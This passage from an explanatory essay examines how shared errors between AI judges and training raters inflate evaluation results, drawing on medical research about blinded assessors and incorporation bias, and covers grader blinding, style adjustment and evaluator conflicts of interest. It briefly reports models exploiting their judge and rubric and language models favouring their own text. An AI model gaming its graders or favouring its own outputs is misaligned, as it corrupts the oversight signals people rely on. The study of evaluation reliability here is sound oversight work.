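The last column assumes that all wrong options are equally attractive. Many questions have one especially tempting wrong option, so even models with unrelated weaknesses would choose the same wrong answer more often than the column shows. But tempting options can't explain some matches, which were far too close. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions they both missed, although neither company had announced a connection between them.

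Models from the same company shared modestly more errors, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and, where known, architecture and size.

One model's answers then served as the answer key for the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it counted the mistakes they shared with it as correct. It underrated more accurate models, whose correct answers it sometimes marked as wrong. Such a judge could therefore exaggerate a policy's early progress and hide some of its later progress.

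*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA, a statistic for comparing models of different accuracy. CAPA has the same form as kappa, (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), but calculates both observed and expected agreement differently.

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each picks according to the probabilities it assigns. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct option, and every question has k options, then

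expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

For two models that are each 80 percent accurate on four-option questions, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 / 3, or 0.653. The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option. If the models actually agree 75 percent of the time, CAPA is 0.28.

Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and CAPA, a measure of similarity. Accuracy explained much of this correlation, since the models that resembled the judges also tended to be more accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a smaller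 Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51 against 41 percent).

They also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar errors, and harder questions did not seem to be the main reason. Developers may therefore not get independent judges by buying the best model from each company.

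AI models also make overlapping errors on judging tasks, and item difficulty explains little of the overlap. When Kohli shuffled each of nine judges' errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree, the average correlation between the judges' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

The three leading judges that Hossain and colleagues tested were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Across all six leading models in the study, errors correlated at 0.42 for judges from different companies and 0.40 for judges from the same company, so choosing another company's model did not make the errors more independent.

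The leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of five weaker models. The correlation is low partly because the two groups' error rates differ, so it may make a weaker judge look like a more independent check than it is. The leading models were wrong 11 percent of the time on average and the weaker ones 34 percent. With error rates that far apart, the correlation could not exceed 0.49 even if the weaker judge shared every error the better one made.

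Wrong labels can make accurate judges' errors look more correlated than they are. Suppose the judges are 95 percent accurate and make unrelated errors, but 3 percent of the labels are wrong. The judges would appear to be about 92 percent accurate, like the three leading ones, and their apparent errors would correlate at 0.33. A few wrong labels could explain much of the 0.56 correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured for those three. They report that randomly changing labels barely affected the correlation among ten weaker judges, but those judges made so many errors that a few wrong labels would affect their correlation much less.

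The choice of measure can also make models look more similar than they are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always answered close to 50 percent would therefore have almost perfectly correlated errors, even if they reasoned differently.

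Agreement between different models can still be useful when questions have definite answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that such agreement can identify correct solutions better than process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution. But agreement fails when all the models make the same mistake. The paper examines six problems on which four models agreed on an answer that was graded as wrong. Two of the answers were correct but in an unexpected format. In the other four cases, the models had made the same mistake for the same reason. On a chemistry problem, for example, all four identified the right compound but left out the same details of its three-dimensional structure.

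## What medicine has found about biased assessors

Medical researchers have studied biased assessors for decades. In a randomised trial, they randomly assign patients to a new treatment or a comparison such as a placebo, and an assessor records how each patient fared. Some outcomes, such as whether a wound has healed, depend on the assessor's judgment, while others, such as death, leave little room for opinion.

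An assessor who knows which patients had the new treatment, and hopes or expects that it works, may decide doubtful cases in its favour. To prevent this, researchers often keep assessors from knowing which treatment each patient received, which is called blinding. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) write in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* that blinding has been an established principle since around 1950.

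### How a few misjudged patients change a result

Suppose a trial tests a worthless wound dressing on 200 patients, 100 with the dressing and 100 without. In each group, 20 wounds fail to heal. The odds of failure in each group are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Dividing one group's odds by the other's gives an odds ratio of 1, which means no effect.

Now suppose the assessor knows who received the dressing and marks six of that group's unhealed wounds as healed. The odds of failure with the dressing become 14 to 86, or 0.163, and the odds ratio falls to 0.65. The dressing appears to cut the odds of failure by 35 percent, although the assessor judged 97 percent of the patients correctly. If the assessor had also marked six unhealed wounds in the other group as healed, the odds ratio would have stayed at 1, because only a difference in leniency between the groups changes the result. The same is true when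 comparing ratings before and after training.

### Two assessors for the same patients

The strongest way to measure this bias is to have a blinded and an unblinded assessor judge the same patients. The treatment and the patients are the same for both, so any difference in results must come from the assessors or how they worked. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) found 21 trials with usable data of this kind, covering 4,391 patients. All the outcomes were yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a fracture had healed.

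For each trial, they divided the odds ratio from the unblinded assessors by the odds ratio from the blinded ones. A result below 1 means the unblinded assessors made the treatment look better. The average was 0.64, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.96. Suppose 40 percent of untreated patients fail to recover, and blinded assessors find that treatment lowers this to 35 percent. Unblinded assessors with the average bias would find that treatment lowers it to 26 percent.

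The unblinded assessors recorded fewer failures in both groups, but the difference was much larger among treated patients.

| Group | Failures recorded by blinded assessors | Failures recorded by unblinded assessors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treatment | 649 | 421 | −35% |
| Comparison | 686 | 563 | −18% |

The two kinds of assessor agreed on a median of 78 percent of patients in the 12 trials with the necessary data. Yet in a typical trial, changing the verdict on only 2.5 patients, or 3 percent, would have removed the bias. Most disagreements therefore roughly balanced out between the groups and had little effect on the treatment's apparent benefit. An agreement rate counts all disagreements equally, so it cannot show whether the few that matter favour one group.

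One of the 21 trials is a well-known study of multiple sclerosis, in which plasma exchange, a procedure that replaces part of the patient's blood, showed a significant effect only in the assessments of unblinded neurologists. Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn that this result was less clear than its fame suggests, because it appeared for only one of the two treatments tested and not consistently over time. In their own analysis of the trial, changing the verdict on two of 140 patients would have made the blinded and unblinded results equal.

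The team did two more reviews with the same design. One covered trials that scored patients on a scale, such as one for the severity of an illness. The other, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2014), covered trials that measured how long it took for a particular event to happen to a patient. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reports the results of all three reviews.

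| Type of outcome | Measure of bias | Average (95% interval) | What a bias of this size would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Ratio of odds ratios | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) | A 20% cut in the odds of failure looks like a 49% cut |
| Score on a scale | Difference in standardised means | −0.23 (−0.40 to −0.06) | If patients' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the benefit looks 2.3 points larger |
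| Time until an event | Ratio of hazard ratios | 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93) | A 10% cut in the rate of events looks like a 34% cut |

A hazard ratio compares how quickly events occur in two groups, so a value of 0.9 means events occur in one group at 90 percent of the rate in the other. The three averages use different units, so they cannot be compared to find which type of outcome is most open to bias. In the review of rating scales, the trial with the largest bias used a scale on which assessors normally agree closely (its published intraclass correlation is 0.87).

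Bias can also work against the new treatment. The figure of 0.73 excludes some trials that compared a new oral form of a drug for an eye infection with the older intravenous form. In those trials, the ratio was 1.33 (0.98 to 1.82). The unblinded assessors may have trusted the intravenous form more, although the interval just includes 1, which would mean no bias. Across the 21 trials in the 2012 review, individual ratios ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. Hróbjartsson and colleagues therefore advise against using the average ratio to correct the result of a trial with unblinded assessors.

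These reviews have weaknesses too. In each of the 21 trials, the blinded and unblinded assessments may have differed in ways other than blinding. For example, a nurse might have examined the wound itself while a doctor judged a photograph. The results did not clearly depend on such differences, but there were too few trials to test this well. Average bias was larger for more subjective outcomes (0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones), but the difference was not statistically significant.

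### Comparisons between trials

Few trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors, so most research compares trials of similar treatments, some with blinded assessors and some without. These comparisons provide far more data, but their results are much less consistent. When Page and colleagues pooled four studies of this kind, the average ratio of odds ratios was 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13), which suggests no bias. Those four studies mixed subjective outcomes with objective ones, such as death, that an assessor can hardly misjudge. This could have hidden a bias in the subjective outcomes.

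Moustgaard and colleagues tested that explanation in a study called MetaBLIND, whose senior author was Hróbjartsson. Their analysis of assessors used only subjective outcomes, from 397 trials in 46 meta-analyses (studies that pool trials of one question). The average ratio was again 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18). It also did not fall as outcomes became more subjective. It was 0.94 for outcomes that needed little judgment, 1.05 for moderately subjective ones and 1.10 for highly subjective ones. Mixing in objective outcomes therefore cannot be the whole reason comparisons between trials find so little exaggeration. The interval still allows an average exaggeration of up to 14 percent, but not one of 36 percent.

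The ROBES study, reported in *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* (Savović, Turner and colleagues, 2017), found more bias. It used existing quality judgments of 2,443 trials. Trials with inadequate or unclear blinding had an average ratio of 0.87 (0.80 to 0.93). But these judgments covered the blinding of patients and medical staff as well as assessors, and the ratio was 0.83 both for subjective outcomes and for deaths. An assessor's hopes can't change whether a patient has died, so at least some of the difference must have had other causes, such as unequal care or other flaws in the unblinded trials.

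ROBES did find that the results of trials on the same question varied more without blinding, and that this increase was larger for subjective outcomes than for deaths. Savović and colleagues conclude that the size and direction of the bias are unpredictable in such trials. An average near 1 could therefore hide large biases in opposite directions.

Two studies of narrower fields found little effect from blinding assessors alone. *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* (Saltaji, Armijo-Olivo and colleagues, 2018) examined 540 trials in oral health. Treatment effects were 0.06 standard deviations larger without blinded assessors, a difference that chance could explain (interval −0.06 to 0.18). When neither patients nor assessors were blinded, the difference was 0.19 (0.06 to 0.32). For side effects, *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation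 of medication-related harms* (2024) reports a ratio of 1.00 for unblinded assessors, meaning no difference (0.94 to 1.07).

Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, brought together 47 studies of both designs and rated how far readers should trust each estimate. Their results for unblinded assessors and yes-or-no outcomes were:

| Comparison | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) | Certainty |
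|---|---|---|
| Within trials | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) | Moderate |
| Between trials | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) | Low |
| Between trials, adjusted for other differences | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22) | Very low |

The adjusted estimate comes from a single study with the same number of trials and meta-analyses as MetaBLIND's assessor comparison, so the two probably rest on the same evidence. The within-trial estimate, from 83 trials, implies an average exaggeration of 14 percent, which is much smaller than the 36 percent in the review of 21 trials and at the edge of the range consistent with MetaBLIND. For scores on a scale, the only available within-trial review found a difference of −0.2, and Pitre and colleagues conclude that unblinded assessors probably exaggerate benefits there too.

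### Why the two designs can disagree

Trials that blind their assessors differ from other trials in many ways. Moustgaard and colleagues found that they were more likely to hide upcoming treatment assignments from the staff enrolling patients, and to have complete data. Flaws in the unblinded trials would normally make assessor bias look larger than it is, but other differences can hide the bias. For example, trials designed to resemble everyday practice may blind less often. They also accept a wider range of patients and do less to ensure that patients follow the treatment, so the treatment may really work less well in them. If unblinded assessors exaggerate the benefit by 15 percent (a ratio of 0.85) and the real effect is weaker by a ratio of 1.18, the product is 1.00 and the comparison shows no bias.

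Poor reporting is another reason comparisons between trials may miss a bias. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, looked at trials in four leading medical journals. Of 125 trials that were not fully blinded and needed an assessor, 26 percent were reported as having a blinded assessor, and 51 percent were reported without stating whether the assessor was blinded. Researchers comparing trials with blinded and unblinded assessors may therefore put some in the wrong group, which makes the groups more alike and shrinks any difference between them. The same happens if a blinded assessor works out who had the treatment, for instance from its side effects.

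Comparisons within trials avoid most of these problems, but they may not represent medicine as a whole. Researchers may pay for a second set of assessors because they already suspect that the outcome is easy to misjudge. Comparisons between trials are also selective, since they leave out any question on which every trial blinded its assessors, perhaps because researchers considered blinding essential.

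Comparisons within trials are better evidence that knowing the treatment can bias an assessor, because little else differs. But comparisons between trials are a good reason to doubt that the average trial is off by as much as 36 percent. Moustgaard and colleagues found no average effect, but they still recommend that researchers keep blinding as a safeguard.

### Central review of cancer scans

Cancer researchers often use two sets of assessors. Many cancer trials measure progression-free survival, the time until a patient's tumour grows or the patient dies. The doctors who run the trial at each hospital, called local investigators, look for growth on scans, and in an open-label trial they know which patients had the new drug. In a blinded independent central review, outside specialists read the same scans without knowing which patients those are.

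*Patient, Physician, and Assessor Blinding in Phase III Randomized Trials in Oncology* (2025) examined 237 large trials with progression-free survival as the main outcome. It found that 44 percent were double-blind, meaning that neither patients nor their doctors were supposed to know which treatment was given, and 47 percent used central review. About a quarter did neither. Cost is one obstacle to central review. Lian, Fredrickson and colleagues, who work for Roche and its subsidiary Genentech, call it complex and costly in *Meta-Analysis of 49 Roche Oncology Trials Comparing Blinded Independent Central Review (BICR)* (2023).

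Several comparisons suggest that central review changes the measured effect of a drug very little. *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates* (2022) describes an early analysis of seven large trials in which local and central readings did not differ significantly on progression or on how well the treatments worked. A later study found some variability between local and central readings. *Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes in the AGITG INTEGRATE* reports a trial of regorafenib to treat stomach and oesophageal cancer, in which the two readings disagreed for 8 of 147 patients. The hazard ratio was 0.39 with the local readings and 0.40 with the central ones.

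The regorafenib trial was double-blind, however, so the local investigators were not supposed to know who had the drug. The result shows that two blinded readings can agree closely, but it is little evidence of what happens when one reader knows the treatment. Cancer trials also give both readers detailed rules for measuring tumours, which leave less to judgment than a general impression of a patient's health would. If the rules misrepresent how patients are doing, both readers will make the same error. In AI evaluation, a new judge using the old rubric would likewise repeat the rubric's errors.

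The 2022 review found that local investigators significantly overestimated response rates (the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount) in uncontrolled trials, which have no comparison group because every patient receives the new drug. An investigator who is generous to everyone in a controlled trial inflates the results of both groups, so the effect largely cancels out, but in an uncontrolled trial all the generosity counts as benefit from the drug. The average rating of a single AI system has the same weakness, and comparing the system with a baseline scored by the same graders partly removes it.

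Among the 237 trials, those in which outside reviewers checked the scans (central review) had higher odds of meeting their main goal (odds ratio 1.84, interval 1.06 to 3.18), although one might expect them to succeed less often. Central review probably did not cause this difference. Companies may spend more on checking drugs they already expect to succeed, which is another example of how comparisons between trials can mislead.

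### When a test helps define the correct answer

Studies of diagnostic tests have a problem closer to the overlap between training and grading judgments. To measure a test's accuracy, researchers compare its results with a reference standard, the best available judgment of which patients have the disease. Incorporation bias arises when the test under study helps determine that judgment. The test's measured accuracy is then inflated because its results are partly being compared with themselves.

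*The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* gives the example of researchers testing whether a hand X-ray can predict which broken fingers need surgery. They count a patient as needing surgery if the surgeon operated. But surgeons look at the X-ray before they decide, so a misleading X-ray can cause an unnecessary operation that then counts as a correct prediction. The paper reports the same flaw in three studies of how police officers recognise people impaired by drugs, which all used a roadside sobriety test both as the test under study and as the standard for impairment. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes another case, in which researchers tested how well scans detect faults in the tubes that drain fluid from the brain, and counted a tube as faulty if surgeons decided to operate.

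The flaw is common in some fields. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviews 18 studies of procalcitonin, a substance doctors can measure in the blood to detect serious infection in newborns. Ten of the studies used a rival test, such as C-reactive protein, as part of the standard for deciding which babies were infected. Only 2 reported whether the people reading one test knew the results of the other. Sixteen apparently set the threshold for a positive result after seeing the data, which can make a test look more accurate by luck, as can reporting the best of several saved models.

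In those 10 studies, the bias would favour the rival test and could make procalcitonin look worse by comparison. A made-up example shows how large this bias can be. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a disease. Doctors diagnose half of the ill patients and half of the healthy ones correctly from other evidence, and rely on an older test for the rest. Researchers then use the doctors' diagnoses to compare the older test with a newer one, whose errors are unrelated to the older test's.

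| Result | Measured against the true disease | Measured against the doctors' diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients detected by the older test | 70% | 86% |
| Ill patients detected by the newer test | 80% | 67% |
| Healthy patients cleared by the older test | 90% | 95% |
| Healthy patients cleared by the newer test | 90% | 87% |

The newer test is better, but it appears worse on both measures. When the older test misses an ill patient whose other evidence is unclear, the doctors record the patient as healthy. If the newer test detects the disease, researchers count that as a false alarm. A second group of doctors following the same rule would not help, because they would make the same diagnoses.

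Incorporation bias therefore resembles overlap more closely than bias from an assessor's hopes does. The older test in the example wins because its mistakes are built into the standard, even though nobody wants it to win and the doctors may not even know that a study is under way. When the same judgments train an AI system and then score it, the raters' mistakes are likewise built into the scores. This is why the assistant that flagged unsupported claims in the earlier example lost its comparison.

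Statistics cannot easily correct for an assessor's bias afterwards. *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation* reviews studies, some using AI, that classify stroke patients by the appearance of the tongue, as practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine do. The standards used to judge whether a classification was correct either included the tongue's appearance or did not clearly exclude it. The review rates the certainty of all its evidence as very low and concludes that "no meta-analytic adjustment can restore the missing independence".

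Researchers can prevent the problem by keeping the test out of the standard it is judged against. *The REFER (REFer for EchocaRdiogram) protocol* describes a heart failure study in which an expert panel first diagnoses each patient without seeing a blood test under study or the four facts used by a new diagnostic rule. The panel then sees the four facts and says whether they affect its decision. This order also lets the researchers measure how much those facts influence the diagnosis. Mahmoud and colleagues similarly had the same AI judges compare answers with and without the training rubric.

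### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

In both medicine and AI evaluation, errors distort a comparison when they favour one side, and a small share of such errors can matter more than a large number of random ones. The best evidence in both fields comes from having two kinds of grader judge the same cases. Yang and colleagues did this by having two AI judges score the same answers throughout a training run.

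But blinding in medicine removes the bias that comes from knowing who was treated, which is a different problem from overlap. When assessors don't know who was treated, their personal standards usually affect both groups equally. An assessor who calls almost every wound healed will be as generous to untreated patients as to treated ones, because patients are assigned to groups at random.

A blinded grader of AI outputs still has the tastes that shaped the training. Training shifts the system's answers towards what raters like, so the graders' tastes favour the trained system even when they don't know which system wrote which answer. In the earlier example with 16 answers per question, a new grader from the same pool reported a gain of 1.68 points when the real gain was 1.12. If this grader also added 0.3 points to any answer known to come from the trained system, the reported gain would be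 1.98. Hiding the source of each answer would remove the 0.3 points but leave the remaining overstatement of 0.56.

A medical treatment could cause the same problem if it changed what assessors see without helping the patient. For example, a cream might reduce the redness around a wound without healing it, and blinded assessors who judge by redness would overrate it. This is an exception in medicine, where nobody normally adjusts a drug thousands of times to get better ratings, and a diagnostic test with a fixed procedure does not change to exploit errors in its reference standard. Training on feedback does repeatedly adjust an AI system to get better ratings, so the bias can grow during training.

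The medical figures therefore can't serve as estimates for AI. The average exaggerations of 14 and 36 percent measure the effect of certain assessors knowing the treatment, not how much a chatbot gains from its raters' preference for confident prose. Medicine also has outcomes, such as death, that don't depend on an assessor's judgment. AI researchers have an equivalent for some tasks, such as writing programs that have thorough tests, but not for most open-ended advice.

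AI researchers have an easier task than medical researchers in one respect, because an AI system's answer stays the same and they can send identical copies to as many graders as they can afford. A patient's condition changes between examinations, and a second examination takes time and may be unpleasant. Hróbjartsson's team searched through 537 publications to find 21 usable trials with two kinds of assessor, but an AI developer could collect both kinds of judgment in every evaluation.

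## Blinding and separating the graders of AI outputs

An AI system's answer is text, so a developer can hide its source from a grader by removing the label. This is much easier than hiding a treatment from the doctor who gives it. Developers can also hide several other things from graders, and hiding each one prevents a different bias.

### What to hide from a grader

| Hidden from the grader | Bias this prevents | Bias that remains |
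|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the answer | Loyalty to a company, or an expectation that newer models are better | A taste for that model's style |
| Which oversight method trained the model | Hope that a particular method works | Tastes that the method passed on to the model |
| The researchers' hypothesis | Looking harder for the expected result | Errors that graders make without any hint |
| The order of the answers, by randomising it | A habit of favouring the first or second answer, which could help one system | Extra noise from the same habit |
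| The training rubric | Checking the same list that produced the rewards | Errors that graders make without a list |

Of these measures, only hiding the training rubric directly reduces the overlap between the graders' judgments and those used in training. The others address hopes, expectations and habits. Hiding the rubric can make a large difference, since removing it reversed the verdict of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel.

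Randomising the order of the answers stops a grader's preference for one position from helping one system, but it doesn't remove the preference. Suppose a grader picks the first answer regardless of merit in 20 percent of comparisons, and the new system wins 60 percent of the rest on merit. If its answer always comes first, it wins 68 percent of all comparisons (0.8 × 60 + 20). If its answer comes first half the time, it wins 58 percent, slightly less than the 60 percent it wins on merit, because the verdicts that depend on position split evenly.

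Timing can also distort a comparison. If graders rate the untrained system in March and the trained one in June, any change in their standards, like the one in the Estonian dataset, will look like an effect of training. Mixing both systems' outputs in one batch avoids this problem and gives graders fewer clues about which system produced each output.

Blinding sometimes removes information that graders need, as when WebGPT's graders judged answers without their citations. Hiding a rubric causes a similar problem if it contains facts the graders don't know, such as a correct dose. A developer could instead give graders the reference material but not the weighted criteria.

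### When graders can recognise the system

Removing a model's name doesn't hide its style. One system may write long answers with headings while another writes short paragraphs, and a grader who uses either product every day may recognise it immediately. Even graders who don't recognise the style can guess that the more cautious answer came from the new version if they know the developer has been training it to admit uncertainty.

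Software can reliably identify which language model wrote a text. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned text embedding models, which convert a passage into a list of numbers, on the outputs of language models. The fine-tuned models then predicted with "exceedingly high accuracy" which language model had written a text. Li and colleagues' classifier also usually identified which of three models had written a text.

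These results show how many clues a text contains, but not how many a grader notices, because classifiers learn from large sets of labelled examples that graders don't normally see. Graders can also be biased without recognising a model, as Li and colleagues' AI judges apparently were, and hiding names more carefully would not prevent this bias.

Recognition may matter more when an AI judge grades its own answers. Bansal and Maini cite a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, who found that language models recognise and favour their own text.

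People can also break the blinding on purpose. Chatbot Arena hides the names of the two models from its visitors, but Bansal and Maini show that a visitor can ask the models to identify themselves before giving them a task, and then vote for a favourite. A developer running a private evaluation can prevent this by choosing the prompts and deleting any sentence in which a model names itself or its maker.

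Rewriting every answer before grading is a more thorough way to hide its source. *The Erosion of LLM Signatures* (2025) tested rewriting on scientific ideas, some from human papers and some generated by language models. The researchers summarised each idea and then paraphrased it repeatedly, for example as a simplified summary or a detailed technical description. Classifiers became less able to tell the human ideas from the AI ones as the paraphrasing continued. The same procedure could help hide which of two AI models wrote an answer, although that is a different task from the one tested.

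Rewriting hides the source and also removes some of the style that graders with shared tastes would reward. In Li and colleagues' study, it cut the leakage score about in half. But the graders then judge the rewritten text instead of the system's own answer. The paraphrase may omit a warning, fix a clumsy explanation or add a mistake. It may also erase a real advantage in clarity, which matters if users will read the original.

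### Testing whether blinding worked

Some medical trials test their blinding by asking assessors to guess which treatment each patient received. Assessors who don't know should be right about as often as chance predicts. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reviewed 52 recent trials from leading psychiatry journals. Of these, 44 reported that their assessors were blind, but only 27 of those described how the researchers kept them blind, and seven asked the assessors to guess.

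The same test works for two AI models. Suppose a grader reads 200 answers in random order, 100 from a model before training and 100 from the same model afterwards. After rating each answer, she guesses which version wrote it, and she is right 124 times. Chance alone would give 100 correct guesses on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. Her result is 3.4 standard deviations above that average, and a result at least that high would happen by luck less than once in 1,000 times.

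She may not have recognised the trained model's style. O'Keeffe describes an objection to this kind of test. Assessors may have a hunch that the treatment works and guess that patients who did well received it. Similarly, suppose 70 of the trained model's answers are good, while the untrained model gives 46 good answers and 54 poor ones. A grader who attributes every good answer to the trained model and every poor one to the untrained model will be right 70 + 54 = 124 times without recognising either model's style.

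Comparing a grader's guesses about who wrote answers of similar quality helps show whether she is relying on quality or recognising the trained model's style. If she relies only on quality, she will attribute all the good answers to the trained model, whichever version wrote them. If she recognises style 62 percent of the time regardless of quality, she will attribute to the trained model 62 percent of its own good answers and 38 percent of the untrained model's. This check isn't conclusive, because the trained model's good answers may be slightly better than the untrained model's in ways too small to show up on a coarse rating scale.

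A correct guess also doesn't prove that knowing the source affected the rating. A researcher can measure that effect by giving the same answers to two randomly chosen groups of graders and showing only one group the models' names. The difference between the two groups' reported gains is the effect of the labels, which was 0.3 points in the earlier example with 16 answers per question. The difference would be smaller if some graders who weren't shown the names recognised the trained system anyway.

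The trials that O'Keeffe reviewed also used precautions that AI developers could copy. Many asked patients not to mention their treatment, and some kept assessors and therapists at different locations. Eleven had plans to restore blinding if an assessor learned a patient's treatment, usually by having someone else do the later assessments. Two recorded the assessments so that researchers could remove any revealing details and have a new assessor rate them. AI developers could similarly discard the ratings of a grader who has learned the source of an output and send the same text to another grader.

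Separating graders from the research team is harder when the team depends on them. Conversations like those in Ouyang and colleagues' chat room make ratings more consistent, but they give graders many chances to learn what the researchers hope to find.

### Adjusting for style

Researchers can also leave the style visible and estimate statistically how much it affects the verdicts. A common approach extends the formula that reward models use to predict preferences. For answers from systems A and B, it is

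log-odds that A wins = s_A − s_B + γ × x

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two systems, x is the difference in some feature of style and γ is how strongly graders respond to that feature. Suppose x is the number of doublings in length from B's answer to A's, so that x is 1 when A's answer is twice as long. If s_A − s_B is 0.32 and γ is 0.30, system A wins 65 percent of comparisons when its answer is twice as long and 58 percent when the lengths are equal. The researcher reports 58 percent as the adjusted win rate. Further terms can represent headings, lists or bold type.

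To estimate γ, the researcher needs comparisons in which length varies while the systems stay the same. If training makes nearly every answer twice as long, the data contain almost no such variation. The researcher then can't distinguish a preference for length from a preference for something else about the trained system without assuming that γ is the same as in comparisons between other systems.

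A more basic objection is that style may be part of quality. Numbered steps make a repair manual easier to follow, and an answer may be longer because it contains something useful. Suppose training teaches a medical model to add 60 words explaining which symptoms need urgent care. Graders reward the warning, but because longer answers tend to win, the formula attributes part of the improvement to length. The adjusted gain is then too small. Stiennon and colleagues faced the same problem with their summaries.

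Adjusting for length and layout can also leave other biases in place. Replacing "this may be an infection" with "this is an infection" hardly changes either, so the adjustment won't remove a preference for confident wording. A researcher would have to measure certainty separately and account for the fact that some of it is justified.

A researcher can avoid part of the statistical problem by asking both systems for answers of about 200 words and having graders compare those as well as the unrestricted answers. If the trained system's lead disappears at equal length, the extra words explain it, either because they were useful or because graders like long answers. Specialists could then check whether the extra words contain correct and relevant information. The unrestricted comparison still matters because choosing how much to write is part of a system's job.

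### Separate staff, instructions and employers

Even after blinding and adjustment, the same people are still applying the same standards. Developers can go further by choosing graders who are not the training raters, giving them different instructions, and having a different organization employ them, and each of these changes has a different effect.

Using different people as graders removes the influence of the original raters' personal tastes, though this influence matters little when many raters contributed to the training. Using different instructions can remove a bias that came from the original document, such as a rule to reward caution, provided the new author hasn't simply adapted the old text. Using graders with a different employer mainly changes their incentives, because a contractor whose next assignment depends on the developer has more to lose by criticising the product than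 an outsider does.

These forms of separation don't always go together. Graders in two departments of one company could share fewer judgments than graders at two companies that hire from the same labour market and use the same guide. An organisation chart therefore can't show how independent the graders' judgments are. To show that, a developer would need to publish where the graders were recruited, who wrote their instructions and whether they had worked on the training data.

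Companies that sell training data and also rank the models trained on it have a conflict of interest. Bansal and Maini's main example is Scale AI, which supplies data to developers and runs the SEAL leaderboard, where models are ranked using private questions and expert graders. When Bansal and Maini wrote their paper, Scale AI publicly listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while evaluating those companies' models.

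Bansal and Maini acknowledge that private leaderboards have advantages. Developers can't easily train on questions they have never seen, and experts can write harder questions than the general public. But a company that runs a leaderboard and earns money from developers has an incentive to design tests that suit its clients, which could put a smaller developer that buys no data at a disadvantage.

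Bansal and Maini argue that the rankings could be biased even if everyone acted in good faith. The training tasks and test questions might resemble each other because one company commissioned both. The same experts might also write training answers and grade models, and so prefer models that had learned their habits. Bansal and Maini's simulation with two AI models, described earlier, shows that this second mechanism can work in principle.

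They offer no evidence that it has happened at Scale AI, and say they don't see the effect in the SEAL rankings. Their paper is an argument about incentives, and Maini is affiliated with DatologyAI, a company that itself works on training data. Mahmoud and colleagues, who work at Scale AI, have since studied the related problem of models that exploit their judge and rubric, but they didn't examine the company's leaderboard.

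Bansal and Maini propose that companies publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" declaring their business with the developers they rank. They also point to the finance industry, where rules require barriers between departments with conflicting interests. Both measures address financial conflicts more directly than shared judgments. A barrier could stop one department from passing test questions to another, but both departments might still hire the same freelance doctors. To address this overlap, the company would also have to bar people who had worked on a model's training data from grading that model, or at least report how many of the graders had worked on that data.

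### Outside assessors at AI companies

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. The testers and the developers therefore had different employers and much less overlap in their instructions. This may not have removed errors common to the whole industry, since leading models from different companies share many of their errors. The two companies also compete, so each had an interest in how the other's models performed.

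More recently, both companies have let outside organisations work on their premises. These teams mostly examine a company's tests and arguments about risk, and score individual answers less often. But their position raises the same questions about who sets the standard.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic wants evaluators to have relevant expertise and no equity in the company. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware and office space. Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work, and METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their staff.

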